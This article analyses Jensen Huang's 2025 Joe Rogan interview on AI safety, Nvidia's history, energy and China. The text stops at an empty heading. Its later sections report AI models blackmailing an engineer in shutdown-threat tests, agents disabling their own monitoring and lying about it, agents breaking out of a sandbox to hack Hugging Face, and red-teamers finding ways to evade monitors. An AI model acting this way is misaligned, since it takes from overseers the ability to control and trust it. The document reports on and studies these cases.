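# Jensen Huang on The Joe Rogan Experience: AI Safety, China, Energy and Jobs

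## The interview and the company history Huang told

Jensen Huang is co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing. On 3 December 2025 he appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast of long, loosely structured interviews that the comedian Joe Rogan started around 2009. Huang argued that AI becomes safer as it becomes more powerful, and called an AI takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's wishes) extremely unlikely. He also gave his views on the technology race, energy and jobs, and described at length how Nvidia had nearly failed several times.

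### Nvidia and its interest in the answer

Nvidia mainly makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. It first built them for video games, and AI developers now fill data centres with them. This demand has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, worth $5 trillion in October 2025 according to PC Gamer's *During Nvidia's formative years, its CEO reckons it 'had a mission statement'*. Huang has run the company since 1993, possibly with one interruption. Bourbon & Rum Podcast's *Right Guy, Right Time?* (2026) reports that he stepped down by mid-November 2026 and that the board reinstated him on 23 November, but a small politics show is weak evidence for such a major event.

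Huang's opinion of AI risk carries weight partly because politicians listen to it. *Understanding Jensen Huang's AI optimism and how it influences President Trump* (Donevan, Ermyas and Summers, 2026) described him as a relentless optimist whom the president listens to. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026), the journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote the Huang biography *The Thinking Machine*, counted seven public appearances by Huang with Trump in a year.

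The same position is a reason to discount what he says. Nvidia earns its money from the computing power that AI companies buy, so anything that slowed AI development would probably reduce its sales. In a May 2026 conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) transcribed, Huang said that GPU consumption was "going through the roof" and that even chips four or five years old were rising in price. Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, put Huang's fortune at over $100 billion and thought it gave Huang a strong emotional reason to believe in a good outcome. Search Engine's *One man could slow down AI. He won't. Why?* (2026) asks whether his confidence is "conviction, insulation, salesmanship, or something else."

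This is a reason not to rely much on his word alone, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong. The company history is a fair test of how reliable a narrator he is, because his account can be compared with what other people have written.

### The episode, and the worries Rogan brought to it

TheTVDB's *#2422* (2025) lists the episode at 149 minutes. Glasp's *Jensen Huang on AI, Technology Race, and NVIDIA's Impact* (2025) shows 3.3 million YouTube views, but the count is undated and excludes listeners on audio platforms.

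The time stamps in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), a machine-translated transcript, show the order of subjects. The first seven minutes cover Trump, manufacturing and energy policy. The technology race comes next, then AI safety at about nine minutes, followed by military uses and cybersecurity. Takeover and machine consciousness run from roughly minute 25 to minute 37, and then the conversation turns to jobs. A little after the first hour, Huang starts on the history of deep learning and Nvidia, and apart from some minutes on Rogan's career, the rest is about Huang and his company. The dangers of AI take up about half an hour, a fifth of the interview. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025) took its headline, that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame, from that half hour.

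Rogan had been worrying about AI on air for months. In an episode earlier in 2025, he was appalled by a clause in a budget bill that would have blocked AI regulation for ten years. On 3 July he talked with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies whether people can control AI. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* recounts that Rogan began with the industry's optimistic claim that AI will be a net gain for humanity. Yampolskiy replied that the people running AI companies had all publicly put the chance of human extinction at 20 to 30 percent. Rogan put Yampolskiy's own figure at 99.9 percent, and Yampolskiy did not dispute it.

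His reason was that people cannot control a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) indefinitely, just as squirrels could not work out how to control people. He also described a slower route, in which people rely on AI for more and more of their thinking and give up control without deciding to. Rogan said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy's "all" was too sweeping, since Huang, whom Rogan interviewed five months later, was a counterexample.

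According to Huang, President Trump was showing him a design for a mixed martial arts fight at the White House when Rogan's name came up. Huang mentioned that he was already going on the podcast, and they called Rogan on the spot. Near the end of the episode, Huang suggested that Trump had moved him up the guest list, and Rogan answered that he had wanted to talk to Huang for a long time.

### GPUs, neural networks and learning from examples

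An ordinary processor works through a program one step at a time. A GPU splits a problem into parts and works on thousands of them at once, which Nvidia calls accelerated computing. This method suits computer graphics because the colour of one pixel mostly doesn't depend on the next. By Witt's rough estimate, about 3 percent of a classic Intel processor is active at each tick of the clock, compared with 30 or 40 percent of an Nvidia chip. But GPUs are harder to program. In the early 2000s, scientists who wanted the speed were hacking video game software to use the circuits, so Nvidia built them CUDA, a free software platform for general calculation on GPUs.

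The customers who eventually mattered most were researchers working on neural networks. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Huang explained the training to Rogan with pictures of animals. A photograph of a cat goes in as perhaps a million numbers. The network has one output for each animal, and the right answer is 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. The first guess is gibberish. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks it. After enough pictures the guesses come out right. (Huang credited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Hinton and two colleagues made it famous in 1986, but others had the idea earlier.)

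In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used this method to build AlexNet, a network that recognised images. Tom's Hardware reports in *Two GTX 580s in SLI are responsible for the AI we have* that the network had eight layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers, and that they trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards. Witt puts the cost of the cards at about $1,000. According to NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, the network learned from a million examples and won that year's ImageNet recognition contest by a huge margin over software that experts had written by hand.

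Neural networks were already decades old by then, so Tom's Hardware is wrong to add that they did not exist before. They had lacked computing power and were out of fashion. Witt owns a standard AI textbook from 2011 that gives them about 16 of its 1,100 pages.

Huang said that he and his colleagues looked at AlexNet and saw something more general than image recognition, a "universal function approximator". A function is a rule that turns an input into an output. Newton's F = ma, for example, takes a mass and an acceleration and gives a force. Normally a programmer has to know the rule and write it down. With a neural network, the programmer supplies pairs of inputs and outputs (*x*, *y*), and training searches for weights *w* that bring the network's output *f*(*x*; *w*) close to *y* across all the pairs. Nearly everything has inputs and outputs, so nearly everything is a candidate for this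 method.

The phrase has a precise mathematical basis that is narrower than Huang's use of it. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, provided it has enough units. The proof shows that good weights exist, but not that training will find them from a limited set of examples or that the network will behave sensibly on inputs unlike those examples.

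Huang named two obstacles that remained after 2012: whether the method would work at enormous scale, and the impossibility of labeling enough examples by hand. Researchers got around the second by training networks to fill in words hidden from existing text, which is how language models learn. The hidden words serve as the labels, so people don't have to write them.

### The DGX-1 and the DGX Spark

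Nvidia bet on the method with the DGX-1, a 2016 computer with eight linked GPUs. Huang told Rogan that it cost billions of dollars to develop and sold for $300,000, and that the audience was silent when he presented it. Only Elon Musk wanted one, and he said it was for a non-profit. This dismayed Huang, since non-profits don't usually spend $300,000 on a computer. The non-profit was OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and Huang delivered the computer in person to a small room full of its researchers in San Francisco.

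Nine years later, Huang gave Musk a DGX Spark, a machine about the size of a book that costs $4,000. Huang told Rogan that it has the same computing power as the earlier machine, one petaflop, or a million billion calculations per second. If so, the price of that much computing power fell 75-fold.

The comparison doesn't hold as he stated it, because the two figures measure different kinds of calculation. The Spark's petaflop is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and it applies only when half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. At launch, Nvidia rated the DGX-1 at 170 teraflops (0.17 petaflops) in much more precise 16-bit arithmetic, at a list price of $129,000. A version from the following year came close to one petaflop, also in 16-bit arithmetic.

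A like-for-like comparison removes the zero-skipping, which halves the Spark's figure, and uses 16-bit instead of 4-bit arithmetic, which divides it by about four again. That leaves around 125 teraflops, three quarters of the original DGX-1's figure and an eighth of the upgraded version's. The Spark also moves data in and out of memory about twenty times more slowly, and memory speed is the main limit for many AI tasks. Compared with the 2016 machine at its list price, the Spark still provides about 24 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar, a remarkable improvement but about a third of the one Huang described.

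### The near-failures

Witt, who interviewed Huang many times, warns that the details of Huang's anecdotes "tend to shift around a bit over time" and that Huang tends to reshape the past to fit the story he wants to tell. Checks mostly confirm the broad outlines of the stories Huang told Rogan.

Nvidia set out in 1993 to make 3D graphics chips for games and won a contract to build one for a Sega console. Huang and his co-founders had made three basic technical choices, and by 1995 they knew that "all three choices were wrong," as PC Gamer quotes him. The chip applied surface textures in the wrong direction. It built objects out of curved patches, while competitors used flat triangles. It also lacked a Z-buffer, the memory that keeps track of which object is in front, so every game had to do that sorting itself.

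Huang said he told Sega's chief executive that the technology didn't work and advised him to find another supplier, but still asked him to turn the last $5 million of the contract into an investment. He warned that the money would probably be lost. Sega invested, and Huang told Rogan it was because the man liked him. PC Gamer compares this account with Tae Kim's company history *The Nvidia Way*, in which a different payment saved Nvidia: $1 million that Sega owed under the contract once Nvidia produced a working prototype. Both payments may well have happened, but Kim's version attributes the rescue to a clause Huang had been careful to negotiate rather than to a stranger's kindness.

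The money ran down quickly, and with about $1 million left, Huang spent half of it on an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip from its design so engineers can find faults before manufacturing. The emulator's maker was going out of business and sold him one from its remaining stock. He then asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, to start full production without a test run. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, agreed. The chip, released in 1997 as the RIVA 128, sold well enough to save Nvidia.

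Witt confirms Huang's central point that simulating the chip let Nvidia skip about six months of work and reach the market first. Huang told Rogan the chip was revolutionary, but Witt calls it an inferior knockoff and says Huang has admitted as much. Witt also describes a practice Huang left out, which Nvidia's managers called brain extraction. They listed the best engineer at each rival company and tried to hire that person away. Some of the rivals collapsed soon afterwards.

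The last crisis Huang described was over CUDA. He said that adding it to every chip doubled costs while no customer wanted it, and that Nvidia's market value fell from about $12 billion to $2 or $3 billion. Witt agrees that investors hated the project. He says activist shareholders demanded change while Nvidia spent more than $1 billion a year on research for what looked like a fringe market. But he describes a share price that stagnated from 2001 until 2012 or 2013, rather than the plunge in Huang's account. Nvidia's shares did plunge in 2008, but CUDA can be only part of the explanation, because the financial crisis hit that year and the company was also paying for faulty laptop chips.

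### Kentucky, fear and the habit of repair

Huang was born in Taiwan and lived in Thailand until he was about nine, when a coup brought tanks onto the streets of Bangkok. His parents sent him and his older brother ahead to an uncle in Washington State, who placed them at a Baptist boarding school in Oneida, Kentucky. His roommate was 17 and had fresh knife wounds, and Huang's job was to clean the toilets. Witt calls it a reform school, but Huang told Condoleezza Rice at the Hoover Institution that it was a wonderful school that took in children from difficult homes. He told Rogan that he still wakes up every morning feeling that Nvidia is 30 days from going out of business. HotHardware's *Jensen Huang On Joe Rogan* quotes him as saying, "The fear of failure drives me more than greed or whatever it is."

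Huang's history may help explain why he expects people to fix AI's problems as they appear. He didn't draw the connection himself, but it fits closely with what he described. Nvidia chose the wrong technology, lost its main contract and spent years on a product nobody wanted, and each time it changed course and came out ahead. He told Rogan that he doesn't mind being wrong, because a leader who must always be right can't adjust. After three decades of this, he could easily see a serious flaw as a normal stage in the life of a product. Money is a rival explanation, and Witt offers another, that Huang sees AI as an economic tool while some other pioneers see it as something closer to a new organism.

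Even if the interpretation is right, it explains Huang's confidence but doesn't justify it. Witt says that of the 30 or 40 companies in the early graphics market, basically one was left by 2000. The founders of the others presumably also thought they could fix their mistakes. Nvidia's mistakes were also the kind people recover from. Sega could have written off $5 million, and Nvidia's bankruptcy would have left the rest of the world much the same.

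The emulator story also suggests finding faults early rather than fixing them as they appear. Huang bought the machine because he could afford only one attempt and had to find the faults before production. By September 2026 he was applying something like this to AI. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that labs which can't control their models shouldn't release them. According to Dong's (董) Chinese-language account of the same interview, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he said that Nvidia puts 80 percent of its research and development into verification, that AI labs spend about that share on making models more capable, and that the labs should gradually reverse the proportion.

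## Whether advanced AI could escape human control

About nine minutes into the episode, Rogan said Elon Musk gives AI an 80 percent chance of turning out wonderfully and a 20 percent chance of trouble. Rogan compared this to a ten-chamber revolver with two bullets. Huang didn't dispute the odds or offer his own. Over the next half hour, he argued that extra computing power makes AI more careful, that progress comes in small steps, that everyone's AI will guard against everyone else's, and that intelligence is different from consciousness.

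### More power, better handling

Huang estimated that AI had become about 100 times more capable in two years. He said most of the gain went into reasoning, the extra computation a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. A reasoning model breaks the question into steps, does research, checks its draft and does more research if the draft looks doubtful. This reduces hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and Huang thought this was why so many people now use AI. He compared it with cars, which have become both more powerful and safer. "A lot of that power goes towards better handling," he said, as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Nvidia CEO debunks fear that AI will become sentient*. He expected much of the next thousandfold gain in AI to go into reasoning too.

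Huang is mostly right about hallucinations, though the improvement has not been steady. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33 percent of a set of questions about people, twice the rate of its predecessor o1. Later models did better.

Rogan quickly identified the main weakness in Huang's argument, which was that he defined safety as accuracy and function. Huang more or less accepted this definition, under which a safe AI does what people expect of it. But the worry about control is that an AI might pursue something people don't want, and accuracy would then make it better at the wrong task. Brakes and traction control wouldn't help a driver if the car chose the destination.

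The analogy also leaves out that someone had to decide to develop and pay for anti-lock brakes, which didn't follow automatically from more horsepower. Huang later estimated to Ezra Klein that AI labs put about 80 percent of their effort into capability, which suggests that they have been choosing differently.

### A click ahead

Huang's second argument was that AI won't arrive overnight or in only one person's hands. He said people use it every day and improve along with it, so any future threat will be "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan*). Rogan doubted that history before AI was much of a guide, because nuclear weapons had changed how everyone thought about war.

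The argument is about the gap between the best AI and other AIs, but Rogan was asking about the gap between AIs and people. If every lab's systems improve at the same pace, none of them gets far ahead of the others, but together they could still get far ahead of people. People could also lose control gradually by handing over one decision after another, as Yampolskiy had warned Rogan.

Small steps can also have sudden effects. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, and this one imitated a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier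 GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Gradual progress can produce a jump like this. Suppose an attack needs 50 steps in a row and a model completes each one with probability *p*. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰, which is about 8 percent when *p* is 0.95, 61 percent when it is 0.99, and 95 percent when it is 0.999. Small improvements on each step can therefore take a network from mostly safe to almost always broken into. This is only an illustration, since real agents can retry a failed step.

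The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Huang could also point out that the April result gave eight months' warning of what was coming, which is an advantage of gradual progress if people use the time.

### AIs that guard against other AIs

Huang thought people who worry about AI overlook how cybersecurity works. Security experts at rival companies tell each other about the attacks they detect and share their patches, and he said they have done this for at least 15 years because no company can cope alone. He expected the same of AI, with hundreds of millions of AI agents protecting people. If Rogan's AI did something surprising, he said, his own AI would not find it surprising. He admitted some attacks would get through, but said everyone learns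 from them.

His best example was Rogan's worry about quantum computers, which may eventually break much of today's encryption. Researchers are already preparing replacements that should withstand quantum attacks. The US standards agency published the first of these in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer capable of such an attack.

Events in October 2026 gave this argument a fair test. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models in audits had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that the fixes came out on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and some organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the patches,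 SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. This fits Huang's account well, since defenders with AI found the flaws first, shared the fix and apparently avoided widespread attacks, though with some disruption.

It fits less well with his own comment six weeks earlier. At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, he explained the talk about cybersecurity by saying that "the industry is getting ready to launch some products," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

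PHP is also a favourable case, because a web server doesn't act to prevent its own repair. Rogan questioned the guard AIs themselves, saying that people fear an AI that stops obeying rather than a fight between AIs. Huang argued that living things don't all agree, so one AI's ambitions would conflict with another's. Rogan answered that AIs might well cooperate, because humans quarrel as territorial primates and an AI needn't be one. Huang turned to self-awareness without addressing this. He also gave no reason to expect disagreements between AIs to protect people. Many of the guard AIs would also be copies of the same few models, with the same blind spots.

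Monitoring can also fail without AIs conspiring, if an agent can switch it off while doing its work. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents conspired.

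Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which reported that outside testers had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for its strongest models. This is the repair cycle Huang described, and it worked because people looked for the gaps before any of them caused harm.

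### Intelligence without consciousness

Rogan said that ordinary people fear an AI that becomes sentient and decides to take over. Huang answered that intelligence is the ability to perceive, recognise, understand, plan and perform tasks, and that consciousness also needs experience and a sense of self. "I don't know what defines experience, why we have experiences," he said, according to Rude Vulture. He thought his dog has feelings but doubted that a machine does. When Rogan asked about a machine that imitated consciousness perfectly, Huang said it would still be an imitation.

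He may be right about all of this, but it does little to support his case. A chess program plans several moves ahead to trap its opponent's queen, and nobody thinks it wants anything or feels pleased afterwards. A system can pursue a harmful goal in the same way. It needs to be able to represent the goal, plan and act, and Huang himself listed planning and performing tasks among the things AI does. Nearly any goal also gives a system that plans a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal while off.

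Huang asked how an AI without self-awareness could intend to harm anyone. Rogan replied that he wasn't assuming harm but feared that "we would no longer have control," as Zuhair quotes him in *An AI Doomsday Is Never Going to Happen*. This is the stronger version of the worry because it doesn't require the AI to be malicious or self-aware.

### The blackmail tests

Rogan then described a test that he considered evidence of awareness. According to Wallstreetcn's translated transcript, he said testers gave an AI false information about a programmer's affair and told it they were going to shut it down, and it threatened to expose the programmer. He couldn't remember which AI it was.

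The model was Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. In one of its safety tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and others revealed that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, the model tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

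In June Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In its blackmail test, an email agent called Alex learned that an executive planned to wipe it at five that afternoon, and that the executive had a secret of the same kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic adapted the test for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because both had misunderstood the original. In that version, o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

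When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between Alex's goal and the company's plans, the blackmail essentially disappeared. Direct instructions against such behavior reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7 percent of those where it stated that it was a test.

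Rogan's account was mostly accurate, but he left out how hard the testers had pushed the model towards this outcome. He also left out that most of the leading models did the same, which would have helped his case.

Huang replied that the model had probably picked up the behaviour from text, perhaps a novel. In his account, words about an affair led statistically to words about revenge, much as a request for a poem in Shakespeare's style leads to Shakespearean words. This is a reasonable answer to Rogan's suggestion of awareness, because fiction is full of blackmailers and machines that resist being switched off, and the test resembled a fictional plot.

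Huang's explanation that the models learned blackmail from text doesn't remove the danger. If a model that can send email sends a threat, the threat is real wherever the model learned to make it. Models also learned their useful skills from text, including programming, and Huang doesn't conclude that the programs they write aren't real. In several of the recorded runs, the models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then chose it anyway as the best way to reach their goal. That looks like planning, even if the models learned every part of the plan from text.

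Huang's explanation offers some hope, because developers can train away a habit that a model learned in training, and they seem to have done so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released before Rogan told the story, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in these tests. But it often said that it was probably being tested, and when researchers suppressed its internal signals of that suspicion, some of the bad behaviour came back.

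Later models present the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes another test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

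### "Extremely unlikely" and "never"

The headlines alone could have given readers opposite ideas of what Huang believed. Axios led with his admission that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame, and TechSpot also emphasised his uncertainty. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan* put "AI doomsday is never going to happen" in quotation marks. TweakTown took the story from Zuhair, whose headline has nearly the same quotation.

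Neither article contains that sentence in its text. Both quote Huang as saying, "I just think it's not going to happen. I just think it's extremely unlikely." The timestamps in Wallstreetcn's transcript show that this quotation joins two replies. Huang first said that it wouldn't happen, and called it extremely unlikely only after Rogan insisted that it was possible. The quotation then continues without a break into remarks about machine intelligence from about seven minutes later. "Doomsday" also changes the subject, since Rogan had just said that he was asking about lost control and didn't assume harm.

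The Axios headline was accurate but covered only half of Huang's position, and the two halves are in tension. Someone can be unsure where AI will lead and still be confident that it won't escape human control, but that confidence has to come from knowing something about the technology. Huang's four arguments were meant to provide that knowledge, but they are too weak to justify "extremely unlikely."

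His biographer Stephen Witt attributes an even firmer view to him. *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's introduction to an interview with Witt, says Witt found that Huang believes there is "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, and calls the finding shocking. Witt's book describes Huang losing his temper when Witt played him an old clip of the writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines would outthink people.

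Witt also gives a reason not to lean too hard on any single phrase. In an interview that Pogue (2026) published as *Jensen Huang is a Family Man*, he said that Huang often contradicts himself, and that a friend of Huang's explains this as thinking out loud. (Pogue published it in November, just after Huang's resignation as chief executive and director, which NVIDIA's own announcement confirms.)

### What Huang kept and changed in 2026

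Huang's language hardened through the year. *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* (Tom's Hardware) reports that he called the doomer narrative "extremely hurtful" on the podcast No Priors and said an all-powerful "god AI" was very far off. In May he criticised fellow chief executives for their apocalyptic warnings, according to *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026). In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense."

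In his CBS interview that September, he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. That is a stronger denial than "extremely unlikely," but of a narrower claim, because it applies only to 2030 and people could lose control of AI without the world ending. Huang suspected the labs' leaders of having ulterior motives for their warnings, though he could be suspected of ulterior motives at least as easily, since he sells them chips. He also said that concerns about safety were legitimate, and that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." The title of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go* (2026) includes only the first half of that sentence.

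In the interview with Klein, published on 23 September, Huang discussed how OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Dina reports that he saw two engineering problems in this: containment, or isolating agents properly during tests, and alignment, or ruling out unacceptable methods when giving software a goal. He said that if labs say they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." He supported third-party safety auditors and thought that the computing power for evaluation could grow tenfold. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that by early October Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by agents.

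Huang was no less critical of the people giving the warnings. When Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and without scientific basis. On the day the interview came out, Scribner (2026) quoted him in *Enough predictions* as saying that predictions of doom "are hurtful." He still regarded safety as a matter for engineers and existing law, including product liability. But he had described safety to Rogan as something that comes with more computing power. He described it to Klein as work that a lab might fail to do, and said that a lab that failed should stop.

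Klein doubted the labs could police themselves. He cited a letter in which more than 1,300 of their employees said that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected the premise, saying nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. Much of his revised position depends on that claim, because a rule against releasing unsafe models protects people only if companies follow it even when a rival is about to release one.

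## The technology race and China

Countries put the same kind of pressure on each other as rival labs do. About seven minutes into the episode, Rogan said the world was in a giant technology race, and that whoever reached a certain point in AI first would gain an enormous advantage. He asked whether Huang agreed.

Huang didn't quite answer. CoinDesk's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Tells Joe Rogan AI Race Is Real* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We've always been in a tech race with someone." In Wallstreetcn's translated transcript, he traces the race from the Industrial Revolution through the Second World War and the Cold War, and says today's may be the most important yet. He considers leadership vital because he sees technology as a source of military power and of power over information and energy.

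Huang used the Industrial Revolution to emphasize using inventions over making them. Europeans invented most of the technology, he said, but the United States put it to work faster while Europe was still struggling with policy and jobs. When Rogan asked what lay at the end of the AI race, Huang said nobody really knew. He expected gradual progress, with no one suddenly holding something that nobody else had. CoinDesk described this as a race without a decisive "finish line", which is a fair paraphrase, though the phrase isn't in the translated dialogue.

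Rogan also worried that military AI might make decisions a moral person would refuse to make. Huang replied that he was glad start-ups were working on defence, and that society had once demonised people who wanted to do this. He thought the best way to avoid war was "excessive military might," in the words of *Joe Rogan Experience #2422*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the recording. He agreed with Rogan that diplomacy had to be an option too. Huang's argument for deterrence is a familiar one, but it doesn't address Rogan's worry, since a strong military can still let a machine choose the wrong target.

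Huang also supported President Trump's effort to bring manufacturing back to the United States. He recalled that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, phoned him, described Nvidia as a national treasure and said Trump wanted critical technology made at home, for national security and for jobs. Huang liked the idea that people could succeed without a doctorate or a degree from Stanford. He added that none of this would work without more energy.

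### How far China came up

Neither man seems to have named China as the rival. Wallstreetcn's transcript, which runs to the end of the episode, has no exchange about competing with China or about export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. Both subjects are also missing from Deciphr AI's summary and CoinDesk's article. This isn't conclusive, because Wallstreetcn is a Chinese outlet that may have made cuts, and a summary can miss a passing remark. But a real discussion would probably appear in at least one of these sources.

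TechSpot reports that Huang was answering a question about whether the US had to beat "China and other adversaries" for national security. In the transcript, Rogan asks what happens if "someone else" has better technology, and no country comes up. The article ends with Huang calling the ban on exporting AI hardware to China "a failure". He had said that in Taipei that May, but a reader could easily think he said it to Rogan.

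### The talk at CSIS

On the day the episode came out, Huang discussed China at length at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. A month earlier, he had told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race." *Nvidia's CEO Clarifies AI Race Comments; U.S. Leads* (Miller, 2025) reports that Nvidia then issued a softer version of his remark, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America." At CSIS, Huang joked that the remark had made "a very good headline" and then gave a more detailed answer, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (CSIS, 2025).

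Huang divided AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He said China had twice as much energy as the US, while the US was generations ahead in chips. China also built faster. An American data centre took about three years, he said, and "they can build a hospital in a weekend." The best American models were perhaps six months ahead, but China was well ahead in open-source models, which anyone can download and build on. On applications, Huang guessed that 80 percent of Chinese people would say AI does more good than harm, and that the proportions would be reversed in the US. This worried him because "whoever applies the technology first and most wins that industrial revolution."

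Huang complained that the US and Chinese governments had shut Nvidia out of China, which meant the US had conceded the world's second-largest technology market. He said that this hadn't held China back, and that its chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, China would gain on everyone else by a factor of about 1.6 a year and close a tenfold gap in five years. But China's total chip output grew by a little over a fifth in 2024, so the doubling could only describe part of the industry, such as AI chips.

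Huang cited 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, as a precedent. He said restrictions abroad left the Chinese company Huawei with a home market of a billion phone users, which it used to grow before exporting to much of the developing world. He expected China to do the same with AI. For American exports, he proposed first keeping sensitive technology from adversaries, then giving American companies the best chips before others, and then selling as widely as possible. The profits would pay for research and enrich the economy, which would help pay for the military.

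Huang also mocked reports that people were smuggling his chips. A GPU for a data centre weighs two tons, he said, and he would love to see someone try. Five days later, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Huang was describing a complete rack, but these chips also come on boards that one person can carry.

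### The H200 decision

On the day of that announcement, 8 December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's best at the time, which Trump did not include in the permission. Its raw calculating speed is still more than six times that of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China under earlier rules.

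The Commerce Department set the detailed terms in January 2026. It would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, as it had before. Shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's US sales of the same chip, and Nvidia had to show that American buyers wouldn't go short. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the buyers had to guard against military use. The government would collect its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, entered the US for testing. These terms are close to the priorities Huang had listed at CSIS.

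China then became the obstacle. In January the press reported that Chinese customs officers had orders to stop the chips, although Beijing later approved some purchases. In February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the licences and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. In April Huang was still describing the market as conceded. In June Fortune (2026) reported that he believed the US could best win the race by staying open to global competition.

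Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, through remote access to data centres abroad. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of access.

### The case for export controls

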